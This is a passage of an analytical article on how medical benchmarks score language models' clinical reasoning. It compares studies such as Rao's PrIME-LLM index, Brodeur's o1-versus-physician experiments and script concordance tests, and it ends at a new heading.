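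The score ignores where the correct diagnosis appears on the list and what else is on it. One published case was an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. OpenAI's o1-preview put skin anthrax first and the correct infection third, and its list got a 5.

Cannot-miss diagnoses are conditions so dangerous that a doctor should consider them even when they are unlikely. Experts choose them for each case, and the grader records what share of these diagnoses the list includes. This measure doesn't penalize long lists either.

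All-or-nothing marking has the opposite bias. In a select-all-that-apply question, the test-taker selects every candidate that belongs, and a single mistake fails the whole question. If a model judges each candidate correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a question with n candidates fully right with probability pⁿ. With eight candidates per question, a model that judges 90% of candidates correctly fails 57% of questions, and one that judges 80% correctly fails 83%.

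### The study in which lists were the weakest stage

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with online teaching cases. Each vignette unfolds in steps, with select-all questions on the differential diagnosis, then on which tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment, plus some miscellaneous questions. Each model went through every vignette three times. This produced 16,254 replies, which works out to 258 questions per run, or about nine per vignette. Nine medical students marked the replies against the manual's answer key, with one student marking each reply.

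The models did worst on differential diagnosis, where the failure rate (the share of questions not answered fully correctly) often exceeded 80%. They did best on final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the team works, reports in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

Rao and colleagues also report overall accuracy between 81% and 90%, even though the models failed four in five differential questions. This is probably because accuracy gave partial credit and the failure rate did not. Their regression analysis supports this explanation. Accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final diagnosis, but the gap would have to be about 70 points if both figures counted only perfect answers. So the models probably got most of each differential right but rarely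 all of it.

Rao and colleagues attribute the failures to a flaw in how models reason. They argue that doctors keep several possibilities open, while models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate alone can't show this, because a model that marked only one condition and a model that marked every correct condition plus one extra would both fail the question, though only the first settled too early. To support the claim, the team would need to count how many conditions the models left out and how many they wrongly added.

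The good results on final diagnosis also need careful interpretation, because the models received the next batch of findings however well they had answered the previous question. A model that left out the clot would still see the scan that showed it. In a hospital, doctors use the list to choose which scan the patient gets, so a missing condition can delay the rest of the patient's care. Tests in which the model has to request each finding are closer to hospital practice. The vignettes are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. That could have raised their scores on the final diagnosis, but it can't explain why they did badly on the differential.

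### An index made from the area of a polygon

Rao and colleagues combine the accuracies in the five categories into one number, the PrIME-LLM score, to reward models that do well in all of them. They plot the accuracies on a radar chart, with one axis per category, and join the points to form a polygon. The score is the polygon's area divided by the area for a model with 100% in every category.

This has a simple formula. Neighbouring axes are 72° apart, so the triangle between two scores a and b has area ½ · a · b · sin 72°. The polygon consists of five such triangles, and the factor ½ sin 72° cancels when one area is divided by the other. The score is therefore the mean of the products of neighbouring scores:

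PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

If a model scores r in every category, its PrIME-LLM score is r², and squaring widens the differences between high scores. The models' accuracies ran from 0.81 to 0.90, a spread of 9 points. Squaring those two numbers gives 0.66 and 0.81, a spread of 15 points. The actual PrIME-LLM scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring the accuracies would have produced almost all of this wider spread, which Rao and colleagues present as evidence that their index shows differences accuracy misses. Squaring also increases the random variation between runs by about the same factor, so it doesn't make two models easier to tell apart. The index and plain accuracy ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.98).

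The formula also makes the score depend on the order of the axes, which has no medical significance. A model with perfect scores on three categories and zero on the other two gets 0.4 if its three good categories are next to each other, as in (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), because two of the five products are 1. It gets only 0.2 if they are spread out, as in (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), because only the last and first are neighbours.

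The index doesn't always reward balance, either. A model that scores 0.6 in all five categories has the same average as those two, but its PrIME-LLM score is 0.36, lower than the 0.4 for a model that fails two categories completely. This doesn't matter much for the 21 models in the study, whose scores were fairly even, but it would for models with more uneven scores. Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) that the index is new and that few researchers have validated it.

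### Six experiments with doctors for comparison

Seventeen days after that study came out, *Science* published one with a very different conclusion. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series against physicians in six experiments and reported that language models "have now eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". The first five experiments used o1-preview, from September 2024, and the sixth used the full o1.

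| Experiment | Cases | Model | Physicians | Model significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzle cases: right diagnosis on the list | 143 | 78.3% | Lower, on 101 of the cases | Reported as ahead |
| Written reasoning: perfect marks | 20, in 4 stages | 78 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 | Yes |
| Same cases: median share of cannot-miss diagnoses | 18 | 92% | Not significantly different | No |
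| Treatment decisions: median score | 5 | 89% | 34% | Yes |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases: median score | 6 | 97% | 74% | No (P = 0.055) |
| Estimating probabilities | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more varied | Ahead on one case |
| Emergency patients: right or very close diagnosis in a list of five | 76 | 67% to 82% | 50% to 79% | At two of three stages |

The 143 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly prints a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital for an expert to solve. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on this series since the 1950s. o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. On 70 cases that an earlier study had given to GPT-4, o1-preview had an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. In 136 cases, the team also asked o1-preview which test to order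 next, and two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5%.

To check for memorization, the team compared cases from before and after the model's training cutoff. The model's accuracy was 79.8% (87 of 109) on the older cases and 73.5% (25 of 34) on the newer ones, a difference well within chance (P = 0.59). With only 34 newer cases, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of memorization, but it rules out that the model was mostly reciting memorized cases.

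In the second experiment, the model worked through 20 teaching cases and wrote out its reasoning at each of four stages. Two physicians graded the write-ups on R-IDEA, a ten-point scale that measures how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. Language models have an advantage on this scale because they write thoroughly.

In the treatment experiment, the model scored 89% and physicians without GPT-4 scored 34%, the comparison the press quoted most. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The Landmark cases come from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, whose researchers never released them publicly so that nobody could memorize them. The model led physicians by 20 points on these cases, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41 points. Six cases are too few to show whether the advantage was large or absent.

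Most of the "hundreds of physicians" in the study come from the probability experiment, which compared o1-preview with 553 practitioners who had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. Of these practitioners, 61 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. o1-preview's clearest success was on a case of possible heart disease. According to a preprint of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the correct probability after a positive test was between 2% and 11%, and the median answers were 10.9% for o1-preview, 68.7% for GPT-4 and 70% for clinicians. On a case of suspected urinary infection, the correct probability after a positive test was at most 8.3%, but o1-preview, GPT-4 and clinicians all gave medians of 80% or more.

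### The emergency patients

The sixth experiment used real patients. The preprint describes how the team drew them at random from two weeks of arrivals at the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, taking only patients whom the hospital then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. The team took the text of each patient's record at three points:

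- At triage, the record held the nurse's note, the main complaint, the vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis.
- After the emergency doctor's assessment, it also held the doctor's notes, blood tests and imaging reports.
- On admission, it also held the ward team's notes.

At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other internists read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to determine what the patient had, and then gave each list a Bond score. To hide the source of the lists, the team used another language model to expand abbreviations and put them all in the same format. When asked to guess who had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of lists and the other for 94%. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of lists before discussing their differences, which shows how much judgement the Bond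 score involves.

The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients, out of 76, with an exact or very close diagnosis on the list:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

In Brodeur and colleagues' figures, the model led the two physicians by 9 and 13 patients at triage, by 8 and 15 at the second stage, and by 2 and 9 on admission. Its advantage was about the same at the first two stages and halved at the third, where it was no longer significant. This differs slightly from their statement that the gap was widest at triage, where doctors know least.

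The absolute scores probably overstate the diagnostic ability of both the model and the two physicians. The notes from the second stage onward contained the treating doctors' own assessment of the patient, so part of the task was to read what those doctors already suspected. The comparison between the model and the physicians is still fair because they saw the same notes.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026) that the task was to write a second opinion, and that nobody had to make a decision in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study doesn't say which patients the model got wrong. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, makes the fairly modest claim in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning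 Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the result shows the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data and isn't an artefact of tidy vignettes.

### Whether long lists explain the model's lead

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, argues that the scoring in Brodeur's study favours whoever writes the most. In the treatment experiment, one question about a patient with weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items, and no item deducted points. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food. In a puzzle case about a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still marked the plan "helpful".

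This is a good objection to the 89% figure but a weaker one to the study as a whole, because two of the experiments limited the length of the answer. In the emergency experiment, everyone could list at most five diagnoses, and the Landmark cases asked for three diagnoses and three next steps. The model scored higher in both, although its lead on the Landmark cases wasn't significant. GPT-4 could also write at length on the treatment cases, and it scored only 42%.

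*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of list length more directly. The team gave 302 of the journal's puzzle cases to 20 internists and to Google's AMIE, a model specialized for diagnosis. AMIE's ten-item lists contained the right diagnosis 59.1% of the time, and the internists' lists, which typically had six items, contained it 33.6% of the time. When the team cut AMIE's list for each case to the length of the doctors' list, its accuracy was still 59.4%. Shortening a list can't make it more accurate, so the small increase presumably comes from the grading. Specialists who had first written their own list for the case also rated AMIE's lists as more appropriate than the doctors', which suggests that the extra entries weren't filler.

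Chan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer lists than GPT-4 on the same series (about 12 items against 9) but included the right diagnosis less often (48% of cases against 64%). The models were tested on different cases, so this is only rough evidence. Their average Bond scores were both 4.2 because DeepSeek-R1 got more partial credit for near misses.

Most of the physician scores in Brodeur's study come from earlier publications that used different graders. Differences in grading strictness could account for some of the 55-point gap on the treatment cases. The emergency experiment doesn't have this problem, because the same two people graded all the lists without knowing who wrote them. It is the best evidence in the paper that a model can write a better list than a doctor, though it compared the model with only two doctors.

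### Why the two studies reached opposite verdicts

Both studies tested OpenAI's o1. In Rao's study, it was in a group of models that all failed more than 80% of the differential questions, according to the hospital's summary. In Brodeur's, its list included the right diagnosis or something very close for two-thirds of emergency patients at triage. The cases were different, but the scoring probably matters more. Rao and colleagues checked whether the model had identified every condition that belonged on the list and no others, while Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the list included the condition the patient turned out to have. A model that usually includes the right diagnosis but often misjudges one of the other conditions would do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

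Rao and colleagues also left reasoning settings off wherever a model had one, to test the basic version. This may have lowered some models' scores by a few points, but it can't be the main explanation, because their reasoning models had the same weakness on differentials. Those models did better overall, with an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76 against 0.67 for the rest. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking on 50 difficult cases, with nearly all the test results available. Its first diagnosis was right 76% of the time with extended thinking and 72% without, a difference of two cases.

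The remaining difference is that only one of the studies compared models with doctors. Rao and colleagues didn't, and they say their study wasn't designed to. Nobody knows how often a physician would get every box right on the MSD Manual's differential questions. The models' 80% failure rate would be respectable if doctors failed 85% of the questions, and alarming if they failed 30%. Both verdicts can therefore be right, because a model can be better than two internists at listing the likely diagnosis and still make too many errors to work unsupervised, which is the use Rao and colleagues warn against.

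### Early answers are wrong more often for everyone

Dinc and colleagues show why a baseline matters especially at the start of a case. They based 104 difficult cases on the morning rounds of the Clinical Problem Solvers, who discuss real patients online, and revealed each case to 22 models in three stages. The best score for naming the correct diagnosis rose steeply:

| Stage | Information | Best score |
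|---|---|---|
| 1 | History, vital signs and examination | 42.2% |
| 2 | Basic blood tests and imaging added | 55.9% |
| 3 | Specialized tests added, short of the definitive one | 83.3% |

The percentages fit 102 cases, so two may have dropped out. On 60 common cases that the team wrote itself, the best models had already reached 98.3% after the first stage.

A low score at stage 1 doesn't show poor reasoning. If the findings make infection 40% likely and a clot 20% likely, a perfect reasoner will answer infection and be wrong 60% of the time. Some of the rise from 42% to 83% comes from the added evidence, but we can't tell how much unless doctors answer at the same stages. Two physicians did this in the Boston emergency study. They correctly diagnosed 18 and 15 more patients at admission than at triage, while o1 correctly diagnosed 11 more.

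Asking for a list of diagnoses instead of one makes up for some of the missing information. Dinc and colleagues asked models for at least ten ranked diagnoses in a subset of 50 difficult cases. At every stage, the right diagnosis was among the first five significantly more often than it was first. Counting the first ten instead of the first five did not significantly improve any model's score, so a limit of five, like the one in the emergency experiment, probably makes little difference. A model graded the answers and gave credit for a diagnosis in the same disease category with the same mechanism, so the scores are higher than strict matching would give. Its grades agreed with those of human residents 93% of the time for the final diagnosis and 97% for the list.

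### Likely conditions and dangerous ones

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, makes a different objection to the Boston result. The two physicians were internists, who don't normally work in triage. An emergency doctor's first aim is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, so their list of possible diagnoses favours dangerous conditions over likely ones. For chest pain, a heart attack goes on the list before heartburn.

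The Bond score works against such a list. With five places, naming the five most likely conditions gives the best chance of a 4 or 5. Suppose the fifth place could go to a strained muscle, at 6%, or a torn aorta, at 1%. Choosing the muscle raises the chance of a good score by five percentage points, or about four patients in 76. A doctor would often choose the aorta anyway, because missing it is much worse. But one such swap per patient would account for less than half of the model's lead over the better physician at triage, and the two internists may not have made any. The patients were also all ill enough to be admitted, so dangerous conditions were more common among them than in an ordinary waiting room.

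Panthagani suggests measuring how often each list misses a deadly diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues report this for 18 teaching cases but not for the 76 emergency patients. In the teaching cases, o1-preview named a median of 92% of the cannot-miss conditions, which was not significantly different from GPT-4, senior doctors or residents. With so few cases, only a large difference would have been significant.

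## Measuring how new evidence changes a judgement

A doctor can write a good first list of diagnoses and then revise it badly when the results come in. Medical schools test this skill of revising with the script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues described in 2000. Since 2025, researchers have given the test to language models, which score much lower on it than on licensing exams. Medical educators have argued for more than a decade about what its scores mean, and most of their arguments apply to models too.

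### How the test works

The name comes from a theory about how doctors store what they know. According to Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, clinicians hold their knowledge in networks called scripts, which link illnesses to their features and treatments. A new patient brings the relevant script to mind, and the doctor checks each new piece of information against it. The test isolates one of those checks. For the woman in the emergency department, a question might look like this:

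> A 58-year-old woman who had a knee replacement three weeks ago has been short of breath since yesterday.
>
> If you were thinking of pulmonary embolism, and then you found that her left calf was swollen, the diagnosis would become:
>
> −2 much less likely, −1 less likely, 0 neither more nor less likely, +1 more likely, +2 much more likely

The scenario has to leave at least two diagnoses or plans open. Candidates judge each finding separately, so they should disregard the swollen calf when they read the next question. Question writers alternate between hypotheses to stop candidates from adding the findings together. An answer of 0 means that the finding has no bearing on the hypothesis, and Fournier and colleagues stress that candidates should not choose it because they have no opinion.

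The same format works for plans. One of their examples is a CT scan for a suspected pulmonary embolism in an elderly patient with a history of mildly impaired kidney function. The scan could confirm or rule out the embolism, but the dye it requires could damage the kidneys, so the scale runs from "strongly contraindicated" to "strongly indicated".

The marking has no answer key in the usual sense. A reference panel of experienced clinicians takes the test, each member working alone. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the commonest answer. If ten clinicians answered the calf question, the result might be:

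| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members who chose it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |

The final score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage.

Experts score below 100% under this rule. Six of the ten panel members above would get full credit for their own answer, two would get a third and two would get a sixth, which averages 70%. That average is inflated because each member's answer is part of the key. If we mark each member against the other nine, it falls to 63%. A member would have to give the most popular answer every time to score 100%, and few would.

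Some disagreement among the experts is useful here, although it would be a flaw in an ordinary multiple-choice question. Fournier and colleagues report that questions with some disagreement distinguish experienced from inexperienced clinicians better than questions on which the panel agrees. Very wide disagreement is just noise. They recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people, with at least 15 for an exam that matters.

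### The dispute over what the scores mean

*Script concordance testing* (2011), the first large review of the evidence, led by Stuart Lubarsky, concluded that published research generally supported the test as a measure of how people interpret clinical data under uncertainty. Scores were internally consistent and correlated poorly with tests of pure factual knowledge, as expected if the test measures something else. The review found only weak evidence about what candidates are thinking when they choose an answer.

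Scores also rise with training. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, third-year medical students averaged 64.0% and fourth-year students 68.9%, and in another comparison 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4% against 64.9% for 105 students. The gap between students and practising doctors is only about five points, which leaves little room to place a language model between them.

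In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 students write down the reasons for their answers and compared these with the expert panel's reasons. The reasoning was sound for 99.6% of full-credit answers and faulty for 99.0% of answers that earned no credit. Because the panel supplied the standard for both the answers and the reasons, the study shows that students who agreed with the experts did so for the experts' reasons, but it can't show whether the experts were right.

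The most damaging critique is *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013), which argues that the standard marking makes the answer key logically inconsistent. For example, if five panel members answer −1 and five answer +1, both of these contradictory answers earn full credit, and the 0 halfway between them earns nothing.

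Lineberry and colleagues also object that researchers had mostly measured reliability by internal consistency, ignoring how much the key would change with a different panel or on a different day. In the calf example, if one clinician switched from +1 to 0, the credit for 0 would rise from 0.33 to 0.60.

Their third objection matters most for language models. Answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle, so a person's score depends partly on a preference for strong or mild answers, which has nothing to do with medicine. Their re-analysis of an earlier test showed that candidates could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the test honestly.

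The re-analysed test had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, repeated the exercise on three tests with panels of at least 15:

| Who or what answered | Radiation oncology | Neurology | General surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students on ward placements | 51.6% | 63.6% | |
| Residents (doctors in specialist training) | 71.2% | 70.3% | 68.1% |
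| 0 to every question | 52.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Random answers | 35.8% | 35.9% | 42.6% |

With larger panels, answering 0 to every question no longer beat most candidates, and it scored well below the residents on all three tests. It did match the radiation oncology students. Lubarsky and colleagues, some of whom have promoted the test for years, call this a significant threat to the argument for its validity. They found no sign that real candidates used this strategy.

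A test can make answering 0 to every question less effective by including fewer questions where 0 is the panel's most common answer. On the radiation oncology test, 0 was the most common answer to 24% of the questions. Lubarsky and colleagues would have had to cut that share below 7% for a candidate who always answered 0 to score two standard deviations below the average. That would have removed most of the questions on recognizing an irrelevant finding, which is one of the few skills this test measures and others don't.

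Lineberry and colleagues recommended a three-point scale instead, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in the German-speaking countries. That would stop penalizing people for strong answers, but Lubarsky and colleagues found that it also raises the scores people get by guessing. Random answers on the neurology test scored 50.9% on the three-point scale, compared with 35.9% on the five-point scale.

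### What language models scored

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to 750 questions with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The questions come from ten medical datasets in several countries, and nine of the datasets were previously unreleased. The preprint covered four models, and the version in the journal *NEJM AI* covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the journal version. The table combines results from both versions.

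| Model | Reasoning model? | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% | Journal |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% | Journal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.8% | Preprint |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% | Journal |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% | Journal |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 54.4% | Preprint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% | Journal |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the ten tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Their scores are lower than the 90% or so that some of them get on MedQA, but experts don't get 90% on a script concordance test either, so it is more useful to compare the models with doctors on the same questions. If some of the attending physicians also sat on the panels that set the key, their own votes raised their scores a little, as in the ten-clinician example, and the true gap between them and the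 models is somewhat smaller.

The score at the bottom of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1%, is more worrying because it is about what Lubarsky and colleagues got by answering 0 to every question on their three tests. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model scored little higher than it would have by always answering that the new evidence changed nothing.

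McCoy and colleagues were surprised that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was not trained to reason. PcMED Project reports that the reasoning models gave strong answers too often and suggests that training models to think step by step might make them less flexible. But o3, which is also a reasoning model, ranked first, so the problem seems to lie with individual models more than with reasoning models as a class.

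Warner and colleagues have since added the 750 script concordance questions to their 2026 suite and run them on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They also varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open models, which is a cleaner test of whether longer reasoning hurts because nothing else about the model changes. More reasoning failed to help on two benchmarks, but the script concordance set was not one of them. So extra reasoning doesn't seem to make a given model worse at judging new evidence.

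### Overconfidence or a different use of the scale

McCoy and colleagues concluded from the models' answers that the models were strikingly overconfident. The models revised their judgements too strongly, and often did so when a new finding should have changed nothing. In an interview with ICT&health's *Study*, McCoy said that models give too much weight to trivial details and that some of the tuning meant to make them more helpful made the overconfidence worse.

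The marking makes the first of these faults hard to interpret. On the calf question, an answer of +2 has the right direction but gets 1/6, while an answer of 0, which treats the finding as irrelevant, gets 1/3. The low mark for +2 could mean that the model treats a swollen calf as almost conclusive, which would be dangerous because a doctor who did the same might skip the scan. It could also mean that the model estimates the same probability as the panel but uses "much more likely" for any clear increase.

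It doesn't help that different versions of the test define the scale differently. The positive scan from the earlier example moves one patient from 20% to 67% and the healthy 25-year-old from 2% to 14%. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, a benchmark of emergency cases, define +2 as evidence that strongly increases the likelihood of the diagnosis. In the example that Lubarsky and colleagues print, +2 means "certain or almost certain". Fournier and colleagues suggest labels that run from "very unlikely" through "neither likely nor unlikely" to "very likely". Someone who took each definition literally would answer:

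| Definition of the scale | 20% → 67% | 2% → 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence (Mehandru and colleagues) | +2 | +2 |
| +2 is "certain or almost certain" (Lubarsky and colleagues) | +1 | +1 |
| +2 is "very likely", −1 is "unlikely" (Fournier and colleagues) | +1 or +2 | −1 or +1 |

On the last line, a literal reader could answer −1 to a finding that made the diagnosis seven times as likely, because a diagnosis with a 14% probability is still unlikely. Fournier and colleagues clearly want candidates to judge the change, since they explain 0 as a finding with no impact. Doctors on a panel probably understand this without being told. A language model has only the wording to go on, and nobody can tell from its score whether it made a medical error or read the label differently.

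Merging the five answers into three, by counting −2 with −1 and +1 with +2, would separate the two explanations fairly well. The ten clinicians then split 1, 2 and 7, so the model that answered +2 gets full credit and the one that answered 0 gets 2/7. If the models caught up with the doctors under this marking, their answers would have been wrong mainly in strength. If they stayed behind, they would be getting the direction wrong or treating evidence as significant when it isn't. The existing answers can be re-marked this way, so no new ones are needed. Bland, Kreiter and Gordon tried three-point marking on a kidney-medicine test in *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (2005), and according to Lubarsky and colleagues it performed about as well as the usual method.

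The other fault that McCoy and colleagues describe, treating an irrelevant finding as evidence, would remain after the merger. If the panel's most common answer is 0 and the model answers +1, the model loses credit on either scale. On the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, 0 was the most common panel answer for between 24% and 29% of the questions, so a model that rarely chose it would do badly on about a quarter of the test. "Overconfidence" seems a fair description here, because although the extreme answers may be partly a matter of vocabulary, this mistake doesn't depend on how the scale is labelled. A doctor who made it could end up looking for a clot because of a detail that has nothing to do with clots.

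### Checking the panel against a likelihood ratio

If researchers have measured a finding's likelihood ratio, it is a better standard than a vote because it gives the direction and size of the change. An examiner could publish cut-offs in advance, for example +2 for a ratio above 5, +1 for 1.5 to 5, 0 for about 0.67 to 1.5, −1 for 0.2 to 0.67, and −2 below 0.2. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but every candidate would know them. If a swollen calf had a ratio of 2, the answer would be +1 whichever clinicians the examiner recruited.

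The examiner could also drop the scale and ask for the probability before and after the finding. This measures how strongly the model weighs the finding, which panel credit on a five-point scale can't do. A model that moves from 20% to 33% has doubled its odds from 0.25 to 0.5, so it has correctly given the finding a likelihood ratio of 2. A model that moves from 20% to 67% has used a ratio of 8, which is four times too high, and that overconfidence can't be attributed to the wording of a scale. A model that moves from 10% to 18% has, like the first, used a ratio of about 2, so it earns full marks for the update even if the examiner disagrees with its starting point.

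When a panel and a likelihood ratio disagree, the panel may be wrong. In the probability experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the typical clinician greatly overestimated the chance of heart disease after a positive test. If a panel made this kind of error, the answer key would include it, and a model that reasoned correctly would lose marks. A low concordance score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because a model that differs from doctors could be either more or less accurate than they are.

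Likelihood ratios can't fully replace panels. Nobody has measured ratios for most of the details that turn up in a patient's history, and a ratio alone isn't enough to decide on treatment. Fournier and colleagues designed the test for situations where even experts can't offer a single solution, and in many of those a panel is the only standard available. It would be sensible to include some questions with known ratios in every test, to check the panel as well as the candidates. If the panel's most common answers were usually right on these questions, there would be more reason to trust the panel on the rest.

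### Revising a whole list on real emergency cases

Each of McCoy's questions covers one hypothesis, in a scenario written for teaching. Mehandru and colleagues, including McCoy and Alaa, built theirs from patient notes at a large academic hospital's emergency department. An emergency physician wrote up 194 cases, each with a short summary and three to five possible diagnoses. The model then receives evidence in steps, such as a blood result or an imaging report, each paired with one of the diagnoses. At every step, it scores the evidence's effect on that diagnosis from −2 to +2 and re-ranks the whole list. Two more emergency physicians independently scored all 787 steps, and a third settled their disagreements.

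This breaks two of the usual rules. Fournier and colleagues advise against letting a case develop from question to question, because the answers are then no longer independent. Mehandru and colleagues do this deliberately, since doctors in an emergency department build each judgement on the last. The panel is also far smaller than the recommended 10 to 20 people, which Mehandru and colleagues attribute to the amount of specialist time the work required. Each step therefore has one agreed answer, with no spread of opinion on which to base partial credit.

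They award credit by distance instead, using a statistic called weighted kappa. An answer one step from the physicians' answer counts as a quarter of the largest possible error, two steps as half, and −2 against +2 as the full error. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total error to the error expected from chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model that answers +2 when the physicians' answer is +1 loses much less credit than it would in McCoy's test.

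The table gives the kappa for the updates, then how well each model's final ranking correlated with the physicians' ranking, and how often its top choice was right.

| Model | Updates (kappa) | Final ranking (correlation) | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.627 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.634 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.601 | 68.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.610 | 65.5% |
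| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.573 | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.602 | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.672 | 0.562 | 62.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.443 | 49.5% |

The two physicians gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time, and their final rankings had a correlation of 0.766. The best model's correlation with the agreed ranking was 0.634, so the models were further from the physicians than the physicians were from each other. There is no kappa for the two physicians on the individual updates, so it isn't clear whether 0.69 is good.

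Apart from Phi-4, a small model, the models had nearly equal kappas. GPT-5.2 scored about the same with and without thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly but significantly worse with it. With thinking, Claude gave a non-zero score 737 times, compared with 418 without it and 323 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That looks like McCoy's complaint about models that treat every finding as significant. Yet Claude's kappa was only 0.024 below GPT-5.2's, both with thinking, presumably because weighted kappa gives only a small penalty for answering +1 instead of 0. Weighted kappa is also lenient towards exaggerated scores, but treating too many findings as significant is more likely to be a real fault.

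Mehandru and colleagues then gave the models a physician's one-sentence explanation of each step. Kappa rose to between 0.76 and 0.81 for every model except Phi-4, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's final diagnosis was right 85.6% of the time. They take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but can't organize it. But some explanations nearly state the answer. One says that abdominal tenderness doesn't usually accompany a pulmonary embolism, which makes the embolism the least likely diagnosis. A model could copy that conclusion without reasoning any better, and Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may work partly by pointing to the diagnosis that matters.

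Another of their comparisons suggests the opposite. As a test of knowledge, they showed the models all the evidence at once and asked for the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 61.9% right this way and 70.1% when it worked through the evidence in steps. Every other model except Phi-4 also did better step by step, whereas models that were bad at updating should have done worse. However, the all-at-once version allowed only the name of a diagnosis as a reply, while the stepwise version left room for a sentence of reasoning each time.

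Accuracy fell as evidence accumulated. GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the right diagnosis first in 73.7% of cases after the first step and 69.2% after the fifth, and Phi-4 dropped from 68.0% to 43.6%. Mehandru and colleagues think early errors carry forward. Part of the drop comes from the change in patients, since only 78 of the 194 cases have a fifth step and those cases have the most diagnoses to choose between. But the first three steps cover almost exactly the same patients, and most models became less accurate over those steps too. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 71.1% to 62.2% despite the added information.

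## Making the model gather information and decide when to stop

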